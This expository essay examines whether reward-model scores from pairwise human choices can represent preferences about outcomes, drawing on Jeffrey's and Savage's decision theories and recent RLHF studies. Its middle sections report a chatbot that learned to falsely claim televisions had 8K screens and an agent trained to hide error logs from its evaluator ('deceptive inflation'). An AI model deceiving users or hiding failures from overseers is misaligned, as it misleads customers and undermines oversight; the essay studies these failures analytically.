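Someone could conceivably have an object-preference without any propositional preference. A woman might say she prefers the glowing picture of the fisherman to the grey one, yet not care which of them she looked at, owned or showed to anyone, or which a website deleted. She might still feel warmer towards the glowing one whenever she thought of it. We could call that a preference without contradicting ourselves, but nobody could do anything to satisfy it.

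A more natural example is a man who prefers one of his late grandmothers to the other, though he can no longer do anything about either. Even he would probably rather have had another afternoon with the one he prefers. Cases where someone prefers a thing without preferring some state of affairs are therefore rare at best. People may still like things for their own sake, and this may explain much of what they want. But acting on another person's preference means bringing about some state of affairs, and the name of a thing doesn't specify which one.

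### Four readings of a choice between images

When an annotator compares the two pictures for "an old fisherman mending a net at dawn" and says "I prefer this one", she names a thing, the picture. She may mean that she would rather look at it, that the system should produce it for this request, that it should exist, or that it is a better picture of what the caption describes.

Suppose she knows that the user who typed the caption wants a phone background. She would rather look at the glowing picture, and she thinks the user would too, so she wants the system to produce it. But she is tired of glowing pictures, of which the internet already has millions, and would rather the plain one existed. The plain one is also the better picture of a man mending a net, because in the glowing one he is only holding it.

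| What "I prefer this one" may mean | Picture for a phone background | Picture for a class on mending nets |
|---|---|---|
| I would rather look at it | glowing | glowing |
| The system should produce it | glowing | grey |
| It should exist | grey | grey |
| It is better as a picture of the caption | grey | grey |

In the last column, the request comes from a teacher who wants to show students how to mend a net. The annotator's tastes are the same as before, but she now wants the system to produce the grey picture. The lower two rows match in both columns, but they could differ. Another annotator might think one more beautiful picture makes the world better, and so want the glowing one to exist, while agreeing that it fits the caption badly. Any two of the readings can therefore give different rankings of the pictures.

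Some of the readings are ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. He may mean that he would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If he already has a cat, he may mean that he would like a dog as well, and if he already has a dog, he may mean that he doesn't want to add a cat. Similarly, an annotator who wants the system to produce the glowing picture may want it instead of the grey one or alongside it. If her preference is about which picture exists, it must be about which one to keep or which one the system should have made, because both already exist by the time she sees them.

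Unlike the other readings, the one about the caption may not express a preference at all. She can judge that the grey picture shows the scene better without wanting anything to happen as a result, just as she can judge that it is darker.

The rater's preference for the glowing picture itself is the same in both columns of the table, so it can't determine which picture she wants the system to produce. As Mulligan could add, it may well explain why she would rather look at that picture, just as preferring Sweden explains why someone would rather live there.

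### Jeffrey's theory

What the annotator wants the system to produce depends partly on what she believes about the user. If she learned that the request came from the teacher, she would choose differently, though her values would be the same. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built this dependence into his decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Jeffrey takes propositions as the objects of both belief and desire. For example, a person can think it likely that it will rain and also hope that it will. Jeffrey treats a person's own acts as propositions too, which differ from the others only in that she can make them true. The value of a proposition, which he calls its desirability, is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that it is true.

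Most propositions can be true in several ways, some more welcome than others. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be different ways for p to be true, such that exactly one of them must hold if p does. Then

Des(p) = Des(p₁) · P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) · P(p₂ | p) + …

Des stands for desirability, and P(p₁ | p) is the probability that p is true in the first way, given that p is true. The desirability of p is the average desirability of the ways it can be true, weighted by their probabilities.

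Let p be the proposition that a chatbot gives a confident answer to a question. The answer may be right, which an annotator values at 10, or wrong, which she values at −20. She values a cautious answer at 3. If she thinks that such confident answers are right 80% of the time, the confident answer is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4,

and she prefers it to the cautious one. If she comes to think that they are right only 70% of the time, it is worth

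0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1,

and she prefers the cautious answer. She still values a right answer at 10, a wrong one at −20 and a cautious one at 3. Her choice changes when her estimate falls below about 77%. Two annotators with identical values could therefore choose differently because one of them has seen the chatbot make more mistakes.

A weighted average can't be higher than the highest value that goes into it or lower than the lowest, so Jeffrey's theory requires that no proposition be better, or worse, than all the ways it can be true. Consider the woman who likes apples. "I eat an apple" can be true with a crisp apple or a mealy one, with blue cheese or without. If the weighted average of the values of these cases is higher than the average for "I eat a pear", she prefers eating an apple, even though she would sometimes rather have a pear. She has no preference under von Wright's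 stricter test. But her preference in Jeffrey's sense could disappear if the local shop began to sell worse apples, even if her tastes stayed the same.

### Savage's acts, states and consequences

The statistician Leonard Savage had published a different theory in 1954, which became better known than Jeffrey's, especially among economists. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) distinguishes three things that Jeffrey treats alike. A state is a way the world may be, and the person is uncertain which state is the actual one. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state.

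His example is a man finishing an omelet that his wife began. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg may be good or rotten. If he breaks it into the bowl, the consequence is a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is good and no omelet in the state where it is rotten. If he breaks it into a saucer first, he gets a six-egg or five-egg omelet and has a saucer to wash. If he throws it away, he gets a five-egg omelet and may have wasted a good egg. His preferences between these acts follow from his beliefs about the egg and how much he values each consequence.

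The chatbot example also fits this scheme. The acts are giving the confident answer and giving the cautious one, and the states are that the confident answer is right and that it is wrong. Savage's formula gives the same 4 and 1 as Jeffrey's. But in Savage's theory, the values of consequences are a different kind of value from the 4 and the 1, which measure how good each act is given the person's beliefs. Jeffrey has only one kind of value. He can divide "the answer is right" further, according to whether the patient reads the answer, and never has to reach a final consequence.

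Savage also discusses goods. In his example, someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and doesn't know whether the picnic will be near water. Savage counts owning the racket as an act, rather than a consequence of buying it. The consequences are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim. So even in the theory of choice that economists know best, people ultimately care about what happens to them and not the goods they own.

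The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz warns on his blog that talk of "consequences" can still lead people to overlook how complex human values are. For example, people often demand much more to sell a thing than they would earlier have paid for it. This looks irrational if all that counts is how much wealth a person ends up with, because selling a thing then has the same result as never having bought it. But giving something up is a different state of affairs from never having had it, and a person may reasonably care about the difference. If such differences count, however, nearly any set of choices can look consistent when what happened is described in enough detail.

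Savage's separation causes problems when an act affects which state occurs. Suppose an annotator values the results of the two answers to the patient's question as follows.

| | Patient then asks a pharmacist | Patient asks nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | −10 |
| Answer B | 7 | −11 |

A is better by one point in each column, perhaps because even a poor plan is better than stopping all at once. If the columns were states in Savage's sense, she would have to prefer A. But B recommends asking a pharmacist. If 90% of patients would do so after reading B and 20% after reading A, Jeffrey's formula gives A a value of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6.4 and B a value of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−11) = 5.2.

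A follower of Savage can get the same result by choosing different states, such as whether this patient is someone who would ask if they read B but not if they read A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that to pick suitable states, we must already know what the person thinks her acts can influence, whereas Savage's theory was supposed to let us infer her beliefs from her preferences.

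Savage's theory also requires preferences about impossible things. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so a consequence has to be as specific as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's acts include every way of assigning consequences to states, so some acts assign that consequence to a state in which the weather is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum post that compares Savage's theory with Jeffrey's, counts it as an advantage of Jeffrey's that people rank only what they consider possible.

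In return, Savage gets a stronger result: if a person's preferences satisfy all his conditions, they fit only one set of probabilities. In Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences can fit several sets, which may disagree about which of two events is more likely. Many economists dislike this because they want to infer beliefs from choices. Others think this is appropriate, because they see no reason to expect preferences alone to reveal exactly what someone believes.

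A single choice reveals far less than either theory assumes. The annotator who picked the cautious answer may have valued a wrong answer at −20 and believed the chatbot was right 70% of the time. She would have made the same choice if those figures were −30 and 80%, because the confident answer would then be worth 2. In the first case, evidence that the chatbot is right 80% of the time would change her mind. In the second, she would change her mind only if the evidence showed it was right more than 82.5% of the time. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to ask her how often she thinks such answers are right.

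## Whether scores for outputs can stand for preferences about outcomes

Reward models learn from annotators' choices without any record of what the annotators believed. The resulting scores could always express preferences between states of affairs in a thin sense, because "the chatbot gives the patient answer B" describes a state of affairs. But developers usually also hope that people would rather live with the results of a high-scoring answer than with those of a low-scoring one.

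Scores would have to meet four conditions to express preferences of that kind. Two wordings of one claim should score alike. New information about what an output leads to should be able to change its score. If an output could turn out well or badly, its score should be the weighted average that Jeffrey's theory requires. The gaps between scores should also be the right size for weighing gambles, because training that maximizes a chatbot's expected score uses them that way.

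### The same claim in other words

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) reworded the pairs in RewardBench and checked whether reward models still picked the better answer. For example, one prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The paraphrase changes "ocean" to "sea" and the better answer from "Dolphin and shark" to "Shark and dolphin". After paraphrasing, an ordinary reward model picked the better answer about 5 percentage points less often on reasoning questions and 12 points less often on safety questions.

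Format also affected accuracy. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the right solution always has its result in a box, and the wrong one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so its original accuracy had depended partly on the box.

Wu and colleagues then trained a model with a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently. The accuracy lost to paraphrasing fell from 12 points to 4 on safety questions but hardly changed on reasoning questions, and the model became 2 to 6 points less accurate on the original wording. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. One answer in each of its pairs meets a particular user's requirements and the other violates them, and reward models' preferences held when another language model rewrote both answers. People's judgments can also shift with wording, as with the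 rater who gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two similar prompts about a nuclear reactor.

But rewording an answer can change its effects. If a plainer version of answer B gets more patients to call a pharmacist, anyone who cares about the patients should want it to score higher. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) avoids this difficulty by testing models that score a robot's progress towards a goal. The video of the robot stays the same and only the description of the goal changes, so any difference in score, including the contradictory rewards mentioned in the title, must come from the wording.

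### Learning what happened

A trained reward model gives a text the same score regardless of what the text causes, but people may change their ratings once they learn the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and couldn't see which products met it. They questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated its service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again.

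Half of the participants used a chatbot whose training rewarded immediate satisfaction. Their average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65, and 64% regretted their decision. The other half used a chatbot trained on feedback that took simulated results into account. Their average rating barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and 23% regretted their decision.

The shoppers wanted the same thing before and after they learned the result. Their opinion of the chatbot changed because their beliefs did, as it should when people judge a chatbot by the outcomes they expect. A score fitted to their first ratings would have reflected their mistaken beliefs, and a chatbot trained on such scores can learn to exploit those mistakes. In one simulated conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. As training went on, simulated customers became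 more satisfied, but their purchases met their needs less well.

The study is weaker evidence about pairwise comparisons by people, because the comparisons used for training came from a language model playing the customer, while the human participants gave ratings. The participants also had a definite requirement to check a product against, whereas an annotator judging answers to the patient's question has none and usually never learns what the patient did.

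### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had worked out what goes wrong in theory when evaluators can't see everything. They assume that an evaluator forms beliefs from what she sees and then follows the Bradley-Terry rule, using the value she expects:

P(she prefers the first) = σ(β(E₁ − E₂)).

E₁ and E₂ are the average values of what may have happened in each case, weighted by her beliefs, and β measures how consistently she chooses. With enough comparisons, a reward model that doesn't account for her limited view will learn E, which is how good each case looks to her.

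Suppose an AI agent tries to install some software and fails. It can leave the error message in the log or hide it, which makes the fault harder to repair. The evaluator values a visible failure at −1, a hidden failure at −3, and an untouched computer at 0. When she sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, so the log looks worth −0.3 to her. She prefers the empty log to the error message, and training on her choices teaches the agent to hide errors. If she put the chance at 50%, the empty log would look worth −1.5, and she would prefer the error message.

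Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite failure, overjustification, is putting too much effort into looking good, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues prove that when events fully determine what the evaluator sees, any suboptimal behavior produced by training on her choices must show at least one of the two failures.

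Knowing the evaluator's beliefs would help, but it would not always be enough. If two outcomes always produce the same log, her choices reveal only the average of their values. In four small simulated cases, a method that accounted for her beliefs found the best behavior three times, while the ordinary method never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the choices did not determine which behavior was best.

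*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the same idea. If an evaluator praises a simulated robot hand because it seems to have grasped a ball, when it is only in front of the ball, the praise should count in favor of grasping. This work is also theoretical, and developers rarely know what annotators believe. But annotators normally have only a partial view. Someone who compares answers A and B can read everything the chatbot wrote but doesn't see what the patient does next.

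### Averages over what might follow

Jeffrey's averaging rule is hard to test on a reward model. In the earlier reliability example, the confident answer has the same text whether it is right or wrong, so a reward model gives it one score, not a separate score for each case that could then be averaged.

Unfinished answers offer a partial test of whether scores can stand for preferences about outcomes. The statement "the answer begins like this" can be true in many ways, one for each possible ending. By Jeffrey's rule, the score of an opening should equal the average score of the complete answers that begin with it, weighted by how likely each ending is.

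*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) shows that ordinary reward models fall far short of this. When given two complete answers, they scored the preferred one higher 84% to 94% of the time, depending on model size. With only the first half of each answer, they did so 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Nikulkov then added two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. The first is the squared difference between the score at each point in an answer and the final score. Because the mean minimizes average squared error, this penalty pushes each partial score towards the average of the final scores that might follow. The second discourages jumps in the score between neighboring tokens. Accuracy on half-answers rose to between 58% and 89%, and accuracy on complete answers hardly fell. When an answer listing the Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the score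 dropped sharply at the wrong number.

The averages still weren't exact. If a partial score were the true average of the possible final scores, it would be uncorrelated with how far the final score ended up above or below it, but in Nikulkov's model the two were correlated. Developers normally ignore partial scores, so the ordinary models' failure does little harm in practice, but it shows that fitting a model to people's choices doesn't automatically make its partial scores averages. Even exact averages would cover only the ways a text might end, whereas Jeffrey's rule also covers what might happen to the patient.

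### Scores as stakes in a gamble

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn the highest average score. Under this training, a chatbot whose answers score 4 half the time and 0 the other half does as well as one whose answers always score 2, apart from any penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when such averages represent someone's preferences. Their theory concerns lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists the conditions a person must meet. She must be able to compare any two lotteries, and her preferences must not form cycles. If she ranks one lottery between two others, she must be indifferent between it and some mixture of those two. Her preference between two lotteries must depend only on where they differ. If she meets these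 conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

A person's choices between lotteries determine how far apart her utilities for outcomes are, relative to one another. If she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C, then B's utility lies one tenth of the way from C's to A's. The gaps between Bradley-Terry scores come from how consistently people choose between single answers, and they need not match the gaps between utilities.

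Suppose annotators choose A over B 99% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If C's score is set to 0, a Bradley-Terry model gives B a score of 0.41 and A a score of 5.0. A chatbot that gives A one time in ten and C the rest of the time averages 0.50, so training would favor it over one that always gives B. But annotators comparing its answers with B would choose B 54% of the time. They might still reasonably prefer the gamble if A were wonderful and C nearly as good as B. The comparisons don't show whether they would, because no one asked them to choose between a gamble and a certain answer.

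The 54% figure is based on the assumption that people see which answer the lottery has produced before they choose. A lottery's chance of being chosen is then the weighted average of its answers' chances. *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to build lotteries into the theory behind direct preference optimization, in a framework that includes the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. But the rule averages the probabilities of winning, which doesn't justify averaging the scores.

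Chance also affects which questions users ask. The earlier result by Whitfill and Slocum applies here, because two people can agree on the better answer to every prompt and still disagree about which chatbot is better if one cares more about medical advice and the other about poems.

### Comparing descriptions of outcomes

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, tested a case where the items themselves describe outcomes, which might be expected to avoid these problems. A simulated robot arm pushes a small cube towards a target, past an object that it must not touch. Each of the 12 possible outcomes specifies where the cube ends up, whether there was contact with the object, and whether the cube dropped. Friction, delays and small errors in position vary, and the language model is not given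 their values. Running all 80 combinations of these conditions gives the exact frequency of each outcome.

Shi and colleagues first trained a small language model to predict these frequencies. On new layouts, its probability for a hazardous outcome was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it further on comparisons by a truthful judge. For each comparison, the simulation produced an outcome, and the judge picked whichever of two descriptions was closer to it. The Bradley-Terry loss used the model's probability for each outcome as that outcome's strength. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 combinations.

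A made-up case with three outcomes shows how this can happen. Suppose the cube reaches the target 90% of the time, hits the object and falls off the table the other 10%, and never stops elsewhere on the table. Stopping elsewhere is still closer than falling to the usual result, so its description beats the fall in 90% of comparisons, and Bradley-Terry training assigns it a higher probability than the fall. If the judge compares each pair equally often and training ignores ties, the best fit under Shi and colleagues' measure of closeness is about 89% for the target, 9% for stopping elsewhere and 2% for the fall.

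As with the Borda theorem, the fitted numbers depend on how often an item wins, which is different from how often it happens. More comparisons can't correct this. Shi and colleagues calculated before training that the best Bradley-Terry fit would put an average of 37.9 points on absent outcomes, and training ended up near that figure. They also trained the model on the same comparisons with a different likelihood, which used the judge's rule to calculate how probable each verdict would be if the model's predictions were right. That model put at most 1.4 points on absent outcomes, so the comparisons did contain the information, and the error came from the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

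Because of these errors, the robot wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%, when it kept the risk limit that suited the original model. Resetting the limit removed the loss, but that required knowing the true frequencies, which the comparisons were meant to replace. Some of the absent outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that drops below the table and ends up on it. With these excluded, about 29 points still went to absent outcomes, but decisions were only slightly worse on average. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether such training can also make a hazard look too unlikely. In the three-outcome example it does, lowering the fall's probability from 10% to 2%.

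The experiment used one simulated task, one model and one judge, whose rule the researchers knew. The judge reported which description was closer to the facts, not which it preferred. The experiment therefore can't show how badly Bradley-Terry would distort people's preferences between outcomes. It does show that describing outcomes and finding an honest judge aren't enough if the statistical model is wrong about how the judge chooses.

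### Choices between states of the world

Other researchers ask directly about preferences between states of affairs. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. They used 500 descriptions and 23 language models, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted a version of Thurstone's model.

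Because the items were outcomes, the researchers could directly test whether the score of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, matched the average score of its prizes. The difference shrank as models became more capable. The same trend held when the descriptions gave no probabilities. For example, the score for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the scores for individual Democratic candidates winning it, weighted by their chances. This is very close to what Jeffrey's theory requires.

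The largest models' choices also formed cycles in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same link between capability and consistency when models chose between real tasks, but it also cites work that found only moderate consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested separately whether models' investment choices were consistent about relevant factors and whether they were unaffected by irrelevant ones, and found that the first didn't guarantee the second.

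All of these are language models' own choices. They show that the conditions can be tested when the items are outcomes, but not that people's choices would meet them.

Scores that predict a model's choices between outcomes might not predict how well it performs when its work could bring those outcomes about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted scores to seven models' choices between outcomes, and the scores predicted 94% of further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the texts written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

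The models could have done better work, since texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also weren't simply ignoring what the sponsor would fund, because a harmful outcome made the texts worse than no outcome did. Perhaps an instruction to win already gave them as much reason to try as an outcome could. Whatever the reason, the models' consistent choices between outcomes didn't predict what they would do to bring those outcomes about, and the same could be true of people who answer a questionnaire.

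### Whether outcomes are the right test

Developers can reply that a score doesn't have to measure a preference about outcomes as long as higher-scoring outputs usually lead to outcomes people prefer. People like accurate and useful answers, so training on their choices tends to produce such answers. The contractors' strong preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 suggests that this training works.

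The shopping study supports this reply up to a point. Immediate satisfaction was correlated with how well people's decisions served them among those who used the chatbot trained with simulated results. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among those who used the chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction. A measure can thus be a good guide to the quality of answers until a developer trains a chatbot to raise it. This is a serious limitation for reward models, because developers use them to train chatbots to score higher.

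Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that satisfying preferences is the right goal. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a single number leaves out, and the preferences change with context. They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose chatbot, for example, would have to meet the standards for a good assistant. They also argue that a rational person needn't maximize expected utility, so on their view annotators whose choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions need not be irrational.

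On this view, an annotator who picks B judges that it is the better answer for an assistant to give, and her choice shouldn't be tested by how a particular case turns out. Similarly, the quality of a pharmacist's advice doesn't depend on whether the patient follows it or is lucky enough to escape harm. This fits InstructGPT's instructions fairly well, since contractors judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless.

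But applying a standard also takes knowledge. A shop assistant who invents an 8K screen fails by any reasonable standard, but the customers were satisfied until they found out. New information should therefore still change an annotator's judgment when it shows that the answer was false or careless, but not when it shows only that the patient was unlucky. The role must also be specific. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) notes that nurses may be trained to focus on the whole patient and physicians on accurate diagnosis, so pooling their judgments could hide what each profession requires. Li also warns that negotiating standards puts the burden on the communities concerned, some of which have fewer resources for it.

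If outcomes matter, developers could include them when asking annotators to compare outputs. For the patient's question, they might tell annotators that 20% of patients asked a pharmacist after reading A and 90% did after reading B. Annotators would no longer have to guess the outcomes, so their choices would better reflect what they value. But someone has to supply the figures. Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate the results, and argue that even an imperfect simulation helps if it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, because the chatbot then gains nothing by exaggerating.

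Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to make the same choices between outcomes as a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced the model's political bias. The simulated citizens were based on census profiles, but a developer could put the same questions to real people. This would cost more than asking them which of two texts is better, and the developer would still need a sound model of how people arrive at their choices. Asking about outcomes would probably not help with a poem about a goldfish, because the outcome that matters is someone reading the poem, and the annotator already does that when comparing texts.
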